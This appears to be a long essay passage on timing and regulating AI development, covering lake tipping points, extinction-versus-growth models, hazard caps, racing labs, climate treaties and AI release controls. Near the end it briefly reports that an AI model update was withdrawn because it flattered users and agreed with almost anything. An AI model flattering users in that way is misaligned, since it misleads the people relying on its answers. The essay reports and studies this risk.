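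Carpenter (2003), in *Outline of Excellence in Ecology volume*, writes that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to cross it repeatedly. In his simulated lake, it was hard to learn much while staying on the clear-water side, even with rather risky manipulations. He is more hopeful about systems that come in large numbers. If a region has hundreds of similar lakes, ecologists can push a few across the threshold and apply what they learn to the rest. This works only if the lakes are alike, and it doesn't help with a system that is the only one of its kind.

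For such systems, he recommends very cautious policies and preparation for several possible futures rather than a single optimal plan. In his simulated fishery, even a sophisticated rule that weighed several models was unlikely to avoid the threshold unless the data already located it precisely.

### Early-warning signals

In theory, a system often shows signs that it is approaching a threshold, which might let a manager avoid this difficulty. A lake far from its threshold recovers quickly from a disturbance, such as a storm that washes in extra phosphorus. As it gets closer, the recycling almost cancels the losses, and disturbances take longer to fade. Ecologists call this critical slowing down. Each year's reading then resembles the last one more closely, and because disturbances pile up, the readings also vary more.

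The lake equation shows how strong these signals are. Near a settled level x, a small disturbance fades at the rate b − 2x/(1 + x²)². The table gives the results for b = 0.52.

| Load, as a share of the load that tips the lake | Years for a disturbance to halve | Correlation between one year and the next | Variance of the readings, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 2.1 | 0.72 | 1 |
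| 89% | 4.6 | 0.86 | 2.2 |
| 97% | 9.0 | 0.93 | 4.2 |

Most of the change comes in the last tenth of the way to the threshold, and detecting it is even harder. With 20 years of readings, the margin of error on a correlation of 0.72 is about 0.3 either way, so a manager couldn't tell the first row from the second. Daily instead of yearly readings would barely help, because precision depends on the length of the record relative to the time disturbances take to fade. The signals are therefore most useful in systems that respond within days or weeks.

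In lake experiments, monitoring has given early warning of such shifts. In a study published in 2011, Carpenter, Michael Pace and others gradually added predatory bass to a small lake and compared it with a neighbouring lake. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. In 2017, Pace and others reported a stricter test, in which they fertilised a lake until the signals passed preset limits, then stopped. The algae declined, while a lake that they kept fertilising had a large bloom. This was incremental deployment with a working stop rule, but it relied on frequent measurement, a comparison lake and a variable that changed fast.

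Early warning methods have done worse on routine monitoring data. Duncan O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, tested them on plankton records from lakes around the world. Most indicators did no better than chance, and a recent machine-learning method performed poorly. Few of the abrupt changes in the records were the type the theory describes.

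The theory also predicts false alarms. A lake with b at 0.70 never jumps, but its recovery rate still falls to about 0.05 a year as the load rises, slower than in the last row of the table. Slowing recovery shows that a system has become sensitive, which may or may not mean that a sudden shift is close. A shift can also come without warning if one very wet year pushes a healthy lake past its threshold.

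The usefulness of an alarm also depends on how common the danger is. If 5% of lakes are close to a shift and a test is as reliable as the dam survey, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. Most of the load cuts made by a manager who responds to every alarm will therefore be unnecessary, but they may still be justified if recovery takes 30 years.

Nobody can measure these error rates for a system that exists only once. In 2023, Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated from early-warning signals in sea-surface temperatures that the Atlantic's overturning circulation, which carries warm water north, would collapse around the middle of this century. In 2024, Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues argued that gaps in the old temperature records and the assumptions needed to extrapolate from them made any such date unreliable, even if a tipping point was approaching.

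## The cost of delay and limits on both risk and delay

When a town allows less phosphorus to protect its lake, harvests shrink, and farmers can estimate that loss fairly well. The losses from gating AI are harder to estimate. They include delayed income, deaths that the technology would have prevented in the meantime, and, if others don't wait, falling behind rivals.

The income lost to delay depends on how much AI speeds up growth. If AI raised growth from 2% to 10% a year, each year of delay would leave people about 8% poorer in every later year of fast growth than they would have been without the delay.

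A developer that is ahead can pause for a while without being overtaken. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. That estimate assumes fairly steady progress. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* explains that under steady progress, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind. If AI began to speed up its own development sharply, the first lab to reach that point could gain many years' worth of progress on the others, so a lab that paused for a year just before then could fall much further behind.

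### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asked how much risk of human extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his simple model, using advanced AI for T years multiplies consumption per person by e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). All the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors keep the higher consumption forever. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

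δ × v(c) < g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u is the utility of consumption c, and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates that v is about 6 for Americans today, because they consume about $40,000 a year and value a year of life at about $250,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly chance of extinction, society should stop using it when v reaches 10.

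How long that takes depends on relative risk aversion, the measure that Gollier and colleagues used. When it is 1, v rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. When it is 2, v equals 7c − 1, with today's consumption set to 1, so consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a risk of about 4%. High risk aversion makes society more cautious here because people who are already well off gain little from getting richer and have more to lose by dying.

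The yearly risk matters as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, society should stop when v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, society should never start. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration.

In a second model, the risk comes all at once when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that would be worth taking.

| Relative risk aversion | AI brings 10% growth | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI brings 10% growth and halves mortality |
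|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower rows, even infinite consumption justifies little risk, because utility has an upper limit when risk aversion is above 1. That limit doesn't apply to gains from longer life. Jones assumes a 1% mortality rate and a 1% discount rate after allowing for births. If utility is close to its limit, the value of the future is proportional to 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50. Halving mortality raises it to 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67. A 25% chance of losing 67 brings the expected value back to 50, so better medicine alone justifies a risk of about 25%.

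The highest acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on what AI would do for health, and even more so if society discounts the future less. With infinite consumption, a risk aversion of 2 and a much lower discount rate, it is 3.1% if AI leaves mortality unchanged and 91% if AI halves mortality. Any tolerable level of risk cited from Jones rests mostly on an assumption about medicine.

Jones acknowledges two further limits. His planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, though many people think the risk of extinction is worse. In his model, neither waiting nor spending money can make AI safer. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* adds that the model assumes society can decide collectively, which the post calls a big "if".

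Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model so that a pause or investment could make AI safer. In August 2025, he reported an error in the code for his pause results. With the code corrected, a pause is optimal in some cases. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, found that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk was justified in most of the cases he considered, even when he gave no weight to future generations. So a society that decides to proceed with AI may still have good reason to spend a lot on making it safer.

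### Deaths during the wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers the lives that could be lost by delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of the diseases that kill them. Bostrom compares launching it to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He counts only the interests of people alive now.

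His first calculation assumes that people have 40 years left on average and would have 1,400 if superintelligence cut everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Then launching immediately raises life expectancy if the risk that superintelligence kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. Bostrom later adds a discount rate of 3%, and under his formulas the cutoff for launching now rather than never is then 44%. The 97% also comes from averaging over outcomes. A gamble with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 years would, on average, barely improve on the status quo, and most people would refuse it. Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying, and his later models value each extra year less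 than the one before.

Society can also launch later, when safety research has made AI less dangerous. Let p be the risk at launch, r the rate at which research lowers it, m₀ the yearly chance of dying before launch (1/40) and m₁ the chance afterwards (1/1,400). Without discounting, Bostrom's result is that people should wait until

r × p = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is the risk that another year of research removes. The right side is the chance of dying during that year, counted only if the launch would have succeeded, minus a small amount for the year lived while waiting. The table applies this to four rates of progress.

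| Share of the risk that research removes each year | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk is now 20% | Wait if the risk is now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Long delays make sense only when research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worthwhile, and if it is very fast, the wait is short.

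The 2.5% yearly chance of dying is too high for the near future. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is under 0.8% of the world's population. Most people now alive will die decades from now, but Bostrom's model assumes the same chance of dying every year. With a rate of 0.8% and research that removes 10% of the risk each year, people should wait until the risk is about 6%, not 19%. Starting from 20%, that takes roughly ten years instead of eight months, with no change to Bostrom's ethical assumptions.

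Bostrom's critics mostly question the ethics of his paper. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, one critic wrote that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems, and predicted that people would quote it in support of acceleration anyway. The reply was that counting existing people's life-years is one part of a fuller moral view, and that working out each part separately helps. In his preface, Bostrom says he set aside the perspective of minimising extinction risk, which would count future generations. That perspective would put much more weight on the risk and less on the deaths during a delay.

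Bostrom's advice is more cautious than one would expect from the 97%. He expects the most useful safety work to come just after developers have a system they could deploy, because they can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly to that point and then pausing for a few months or years. When he adds tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed launch date to a gate, in which the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

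He also lists ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and leave people less willing to pause again when it matters. It might move development to less careful countries or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take precautions, since such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

### State hazard and step hazard

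Jones's and Bostrom's models both represent the danger of AI with a single number, but dividing that danger in two helps show what slowing down achieves. State hazard is danger that accrues for each month spent at a given capability, since every month of use gives a model another chance to do serious harm. Step hazard is danger that accrues for each unit of new capability, however slowly a developer gains it, since nobody knows in advance how a stronger model will behave. Bostrom introduced the distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step hazard "transition risk".

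Suppose a lab plans to build three models, each more capable than the last.

| Model | Step hazard of building it | State hazard per month |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1% | 0.1% |
| Second | 2% | 0.3% |
| Third | 4% | 1% |

If the lab spends two months with each model, the state hazard adds up to 2 × 1.4%, or 2.8%, and the step hazard to 7%, for a total of 9.8%. If it spends six months with each, the state hazard rises to 8.4% and the step hazard is still 7%, for a total of 15.4%. The chance of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard, so it rises from 9.3% to 14.3%. The slower plan is therefore more dangerous unless research in the extra twelve months lowers the total hazard by more than 36%.

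For a path with many small steps, the total hazard before any safety research is

H = ∫ h(F) × t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

where F is capability, h is the state hazard per month, k is the step hazard per unit of capability, and t′(F) is the number of months the lab spends on each unit. Speed appears only in the first integral. Like the hazard rates that Clarke and Reed and later Polasky and colleagues studied, h depends on the level the decision-maker has reached. Safety research can lower both kinds of hazard, so a slower schedule has to earn its extra months through what people learn or build in them.

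During a full pause, there is no step hazard, but the state hazard of the present model continues. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives the value of a month's pause as

m × A − w

where A is the hazard still ahead, m is the rate at which research lowers it, and w is the monthly hazard of the model the lab already has. Early on, A is large and w is small. Late in development, the lab already has a dangerous model, and there is little hazard ahead to reduce. In Gan's main scenario, where development takes 18 months at full speed, a month's pause with the usual amount of safety research is worth most at the start and makes matters worse after month 15.9.

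This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause at the end because stronger models make safety research more productive. Gan tested how that affects the best time to pause. If research becomes three times as productive by the end of development and half of what researchers learn early goes out of date, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 30% for pausing at once. If early knowledge stays useful, pausing at once is best. Gan's scenario doesn't cover Bostrom's pause, which comes after development, when a finished system is waiting for release.

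A pause can also reduce risk without any safety research, if computing power keeps growing during the pause. The lab then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster and spends less time at each. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points in this way, while one that starts after month 12.8 raises it. This assumes that the step hazard doesn't grow when the lab moves faster. If it does, the faster progress after a pause could increase the risk.

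### Rules that fix the dates and rules that fix the danger

The AI Futures Project suggests four ways for the US government to slow the development of the most capable models:

- A temporary pause, for example by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that companies have to publish.
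- A lag on the models used for AI research, so that companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- A cap on the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as 1% a month for each company, with outside assessors estimating the risk.

It treats the pause as a stopgap, recommends the second or third option, and considers the cap the best rule if assessors can apply it well. It also warns that companies would press the assessors to understate the risk, and that a government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked.

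Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares what such rules can guarantee. The first three fix how the lab may use its computing power or models, so they fix the pace of development. If safety research turns out to be weak, the dates stay the same and the risk is higher. In his scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares that delay development by a year raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends more months at each level. A cap instead limits the danger each month and lets the delay grow. His cap delays development by 25 months if safety research is half as productive as he assumes, and by 52 months if it is a quarter as productive.

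A government worried about catastrophe and rivals would want to limit both risk and delay. Gan therefore combines a cap on monthly hazard with a deadline for the lab to reach each level of capability.

### A cap and a deadline together

Gan's scenario runs from AI that can do all software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything. At full speed, this takes 18 months. The deadline is 30 months, which adds the 12 months a rival would need to catch up. The cap on the hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6% a month for each.

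Without any safety research, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which means that the chance of getting through a single month without catastrophe would be only 6%. Safety research therefore has to lower that hazard by a factor of

2.82 / 0.0492 ≈ 57

Since 57 is about 2^5.8, the hazard has to halve 5.8 times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30. If research were half as productive, the lab would need 34.4 months, and no plan could satisfy both limits. The lowest workable productivity is 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed figure.

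This is a minimum because it leaves no computing power for building the more capable models and ignores step hazard. Gan describes a plan he calls "learn-then-replay" to show that a real plan can come close to this minimum. For the first year, the lab stops improving its models and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, exactly a year late.

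The plan depends on growth in computing power, which Gan assumes will double every six months. After a one-year delay, the lab has four times as much computing power at every stage. Capability research that would have taken half of the original amount now takes an eighth of the larger amount. The lab can use the other seven eighths for safety research while it develops the stronger models.

With this plan, the lab can meet both limits if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as Gan assumes. If research is as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 2% under the plan, compared with 75% at full speed. At 0.69 times that productivity, the plan's chance of catastrophe rises to 8%. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times, Gan doesn't know whether any plan would meet both limits.

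Under this rule, customers get no service from the lab for the full 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. (Gan discounts later services slightly and doesn't count the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe.) A regulator who knew that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could instead let the lab spend 7.5 months learning and then keep serving customers while it develops the stronger models. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of five years' services and about half of the first two years', but an 8% chance of catastrophe would remain. Better evidence about safety research is therefore useful even before any model becomes safer, because it lets the regulator choose a rule that reduces customers' losses.

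The cap alone would allow a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly higher than the risk at full speed, if the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months. The plan's risk is much lower because its hazard stays well below the cap for most of that time and reaches it only at the end. Gan points out that a limit on the total hazard would control the risk directly.

All of these figures depend on forecasters' judgments, which Gan says are not estimates. The 75% risk, the 18 months and the year's lead come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the first two as an example and said it was highly uncertain about both. It also guessed that a cap could lower the risk to about 40%. Gan treated that guess as the effect of a 12-month pause and used it to calculate how productive safety research must be, which nobody has measured. Gan chose other inputs, such as how fast the returns to research diminish,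 as illustrations.

Gan reports that starting from a lower full-speed risk leaves the 0.57 unchanged, but that is because he tightens the cap to match. If the cap stayed the same and the full-speed risk were 10%, the final model's hazard would be only about 4 times the cap. The lab would need about 6 months of research, and a productivity of 0.21 could be enough.

The plan also depends on what the lab learns from its early models to protect the later ones. If half of that knowledge no longer applied to the later models, learn-then-replay would need safety research to be more productive than Gan assumes. He also assumes that the lab obeys the rule, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that the danger ends once the strongest model is finished. This is a new working paper, dated November 2026, so other economists have had little chance to check it.

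## Setting the pace for developers who do not bear all the harm

In Gan's scenario the lab obeys the regulator's rule, and in most of the earlier models a single planner makes every decision. Real developers decide for themselves. They usually know more about their models than regulators do, and they keep a larger share of the gains than of the harm. Acemoglu and Lensman proposed taxes and sandboxes for this problem, but a regulator can set the right tax only if she knows how much of the harm each firm would bear. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, looked for a rule that works even if she doesn't know what the firm stands to gain or how it learns.

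### A cap that moves with the evidence

In their model, a firm chooses a level of technology in each period and can raise it but never lower it. The level can stand for how far the firm develops a model or how widely it deploys one. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and a higher level increases society's gain or loss.

In the model, people learn both by using the technology and by waiting, so what they know depends on the level reached and the date. The two kinds of learning can interact. A side effect might show only after many people have used the technology for several years, and a finding at a high level can change how scientists read earlier results. The regulator sees the public evidence, and the firm sees at least that much. The firm and society agree about which outcome is good, but the firm is more willing to gamble because it captures more of the gains or bears less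 of the losses.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level she would choose herself, using only the public evidence. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not go above it. As evidence arrives, the cap rises or stays the same.

Suppose a technology will run for two years at any level up to 1. There is a 70% chance that it is beneficial and brings society 1 per unit each year, and a 30% chance that it is harmful and costs society 2 per unit each year. A year of use at a level of 0.1 or more will show everyone which it is. Full deployment at once is worth 2 × (0.7 − 0.6), or 0.2. Starting at 0.1 and expanding only after good news is worth

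(0.1 × 0.1) + (0.7 × 1) − (0.3 × 0.2) = 0.65

So the cap is 0.1 in the first year, and in the second it either rises to 1 or stays at 0.1.

A firm that gains 1 per unit from a beneficial technology but loses only 0.5 from a harmful one expects 1.10 from full deployment at once and 0.74 from starting small, so without a rule it would deploy fully. The table shows society's expected gain under five rules for three kinds of firm. The tax equals the expected harm that the first firm ignores. It is 0.45 per unit in the first year, and in the second it is 1.5 if the technology is harmful and zero if it isn't.

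| Rule | Firm gains 1, loses 0.5 | Firm gains 3, loses 0.5 | Firm gains 1, loses 0.5, and already knows the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Ban until there is evidence of safety | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Permanent cap at 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Tax | 0.65 | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Moving cap | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The ban never ends, because in this example the evidence comes only from use. The tax works well for the firm it was designed for, but a firm with more to gain pays it and deploys fully anyway. The moving cap is the only rule here that always gives society at least 0.65. But if the regulator knew that a firm already had the answer, she would do better to leave that firm alone.

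In the example, a one-time gate that opened fully after a successful year at 0.1 would do as well as the moving cap, because that year resolves all the uncertainty. If expansion could bring further bad news, the regulator could respond by holding the cap where it was, but she would have no way to respond once the gate had opened.

### Why slower firms do no damage

No rule can guarantee more than 0.65, because the firm may know only what the regulator knows, and then no rule can do better than the regulator making the decisions herself. The moving cap always delivers at least 0.65, because a firm stays below it only when doing so is also good for society.

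Let q be the firm's estimate of the chance that the technology is harmful. By holding back one unit for a year, the first firm in the table avoids an expected loss of 0.5q and gives up an expected gain of 1 − q. Society gives up the same gain but avoids an expected loss of 2q, so holding back is always worth at least as much to society as to the firm. The firm holds back only if q is above two thirds, while society would prefer it to do so whenever q is above one third. The proof in *Technology Speed Limits* extends this comparison to whole paths of development, including cases where the firm holds back because it expects news that nobody else expects.

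The regulator therefore doesn't need to know why the firm is going slowly, or to push it, which is why she would keep to the rule later. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that all other rules with the same guarantee contain the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net charge. The regulator could add only a reward for moving up to the cap, and she would come to regret it. A firm that would stop short without the reward has probably seen something worrying, and she would be better off letting it stop.

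Of the rules with this guarantee, the plain cap is thus the only one that the regulator would never want to replace partway through, whatever had happened by then. (The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels.) By contrast, she would want to lift a permanent ban once everyone knew that the technology was beneficial, and a firm that expected this would prepare for it.

### What the speed limit assumes

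The model has only two states, and a harmful technology does harm from the first unit. A technology that is useful up to some unknown level and disastrous beyond it fits neither state, so the guarantee does not cover the threshold problem in its usual form. A regulator could still calculate a moving cap for that case, but she would have no proof that firms below the cap were acting in society's interest.

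A cap also works only if the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society is. A company that feared lawsuits more than society feared the harm might hold back a useful medicine, and a cap can't make it go faster.

Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the result to a technology that society can make safer over time, for example by writing new laws or developing vaccines. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how anyone would monitor and enforce them. In his paper on ceilings and deadlines, Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe for each way of slowing an AI lab. The regulator has to check how the lab classifies its computing to enforce minimum shares of computing power, know which model the lab's researchers use to enforce a lag, and estimate the danger to enforce a cap on it. Koh and Sanguanmoo's cap limits the level of technology, which is easier to observe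 than danger, but the regulator still needs beliefs about the danger to decide where to set the cap.

### Many countries and one threshold

A speed limit also needs an authority over everyone who adds to the risk. Diekert's users had no such authority and took too large a step with their shared reservoir. Countries are in the same position with the climate. *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) examines whether fear of a threshold could replace the missing authority.

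In his model, N countries each decide how much to cut emissions. A cut of q costs a country cq²/2, and each unit that anyone cuts is worth b to every country. If total cuts fall short of a threshold Q, each country also loses X. Suppose that everyone else makes an equal share of the required cuts, Q/N. A country that broke ranks would cut only b/c, the amount worth making for its own sake, and would suffer the catastrophe. It is better off doing its share if

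X ≥ (c/2) × (Q/N − b/c)²

If the catastrophe is bad enough, each country keeps its promise out of self-interest, and in Barrett's words "nature herself enforces an agreement". There is a second equilibrium in which every country cuts only b/c and the catastrophe happens, because no country can prevent it alone. But every country prefers the first equilibrium, and a treaty is a good way to settle on it.

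This works because the last unit of effort prevents disaster. If nobody knows where the threshold is, each unit only slightly lowers the chance of disaster. A country that makes a cut pays the whole cost and gets a small part of the benefit, so it cuts too little. Uncertainty about the size of the loss doesn't have this effect.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, who played in groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

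When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, they could reach it by each buying 15 for €6. A player who bought none while the others bought 15 each would save the €6 but lose the €15. In another version, the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and each extra chip in that range cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. A €1 chip in that range was worth €0.20 to its buyer but €2 to the group, so the group would have done best to buy all 200.

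| What players did not know | Mean target proposed | Mean total pledged | Mean total bought | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Position of the threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the threshold made players promise more chips than players who knew it, but buy about half as many. Most of the groups that didn't know the threshold bought fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster certain. Four groups bought more, but still faced at least an 80% chance of disaster, and it struck all four. Players did better than the theory predicts, since a purely selfish player would have bought nothing. Two groups that knew the threshold also failed (first row), in each case because one player bought far fewer chips than they had pledged.

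The players were students who played once for small sums, with one round of talks and no chance to respond to each other's purchases. Communication seems to matter a lot. In an earlier experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues, groups of six could not talk, and only half of the ten groups reached a known threshold. Barrett attributes the failures mainly to the lack of communication.

Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* found that cooperation succeeds when uncertainty is small and fails when it is large, with a sharp change at a dividing line. The payoffs of the 2012 game show why such a line exists. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range w chips wide, a €1 chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers its price only if w is less than about 16. Players would learn a lot from research that narrowed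 the range from 100 chips to 40, but each would still have a reason to hold back. Narrowing it to 15 would remove that reason.

A group that can't find the threshold has to make restraint worthwhile in some other way. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricted trade with countries that stayed out. This made joining in each country's interest as long as the others joined.

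### Races between developers

AI companies also compete for customers, which gives them a reason to hurry. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three labs that face the same scenario as the single lab in his other paper. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and a lab that finishes earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

A month's delay lowers a lab's expected payoff by 0.25% because profits come later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win the prize. Each of the three labs controls only a third of the total hazard, so delaying alone protects a lab only a third as much as a delay by all three would. A lab therefore slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points. If one rule bound all three labs, none would fall behind the others,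 and a month's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the hazard by 0.25 points. Gan's racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule that is best for them, they would take 69 months with a 6% chance.

Gan set the strength of competition in his model to make the labs race at the speed the AI Futures Project describes, so the model doesn't show that real labs have such strong incentives. It also leaves out foreign rivals and the value of services to customers. If the common rule could delay the labs by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. If the risk at full speed were 25% instead of 75%, the common rule would lower it to about 4%.

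The chance of catastrophe in the race rises from 53% with two labs to 81% with four, even though Gan assumes that adding a lab doesn't add hazard by itself. If labs published every capability finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and only part of what they find, and publication also helps foreign rivals.

Gan applied the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. If audits led every lab to raise its spending on safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs would also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same spending under a common rule, the chance would be 4%.

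### When one developer's gate helps

If one of Gan's three labs adopts the pace of the common rule on its own, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That drop is 27% of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. About four fifths of the reduction in hazard comes from the lab's own models, which now add almost none of it, and the rest comes from its rivals' slower pace.

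The benefit of one lab holding back depends mostly on the assumption that each lab adds its own separate share of the danger. If the danger came only from the most advanced model in the world, a lab that held back while two others raced would do much less good.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) make that assumption in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety knowledge advances at a constant fraction g of their top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge. Suppose the hazard is then a constant λ. A firm's profit grows at rate α when it develops at top speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival does. If both firms slow to the speed of safety knowledge, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β) and escapes the hazard. A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − g)α.

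| Hazard, with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5 | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | They race |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | They race or slow down together, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Permanent racing can't last, because the leader gains by slowing even if its rival won't |

In the middle range, a leader's gate may achieve a great deal or nothing, depending on how its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh simulate a leader with a small lead when the hazard is equivalent to 0.9. If the rival will also slow down after catching up, the leader's restraint ends the danger permanently. If the rival will race on regardless, slowing until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, and racing at once is worth 0.345. The leader therefore races, because slowing would give up its lead for only a short period of safety. The two values differ by only about 1.5%, so a small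 penalty for racing could reverse the decision.

Losing the lead may also make a developer less careful. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' choices in laboratory races depended on what their opponent did and on whether they were ahead or behind. That finding came from exploratory analysis. The players also risked only their own payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show how they would treat a danger to everyone.

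A gate has the best chance of spreading when rivals can see it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and the danger lies at an unknown threshold, so only further development adds risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a point by which the race must end, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will stop too. The risk taken by that point can still be very high. With the parameters of one of the paper's examples, two firms that are level with each other stop after running a 78% risk of disaster, while a firm whose rival had never started would stop at 44%.

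If each firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If each firm thinks its rival is probably the kind that never stops, every equilibrium has this outcome. When trust is moderate, faster detection can make matters worse, because each firm loses less by waiting for proof that the other has stopped first.

Uncertainty about who would win an AI race can encourage restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two countries choose between a full pause and a race that carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. A front-runner that knows how much capability it needs for superintelligence may be confident enough to race, but when that threshold is unknown, neither country is sure of winning. The paper concludes that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

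The timing of deployment also affects how much rivals can see. In an extension of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm's new capabilities stay hidden until it deploys them. A longer delay lets a firm get further ahead in secret, and in the middle range of hazards the firms can sustain a joint slowdown only if the delay is short enough. A gate that holds back deployment while development continues lengthens this delay, so a regulator who wants other developers to hold back too would need to make the gated developer disclose what its unreleased models can do.

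## Which of the conditions AI deployment meets

The results so far depend on whether people can undo a step, what they learn from a small step, and how early harm becomes visible. The answers differ across AI deployments, which include a chatbot on a company's own servers, a model file that anyone can download, and a program that works unsupervised inside a bank.

### Undoing a release

A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can restrict it as well as switch it off. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the controls on GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model at its release in September 2026. OpenAI can stop a single task, refuse more requests from accounts it considers risky, and limit the strongest features to approved users. It has also reversed a release. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to an older model, GPT-4o, within days, after users noticed that it flattered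 them and agreed with almost anything.

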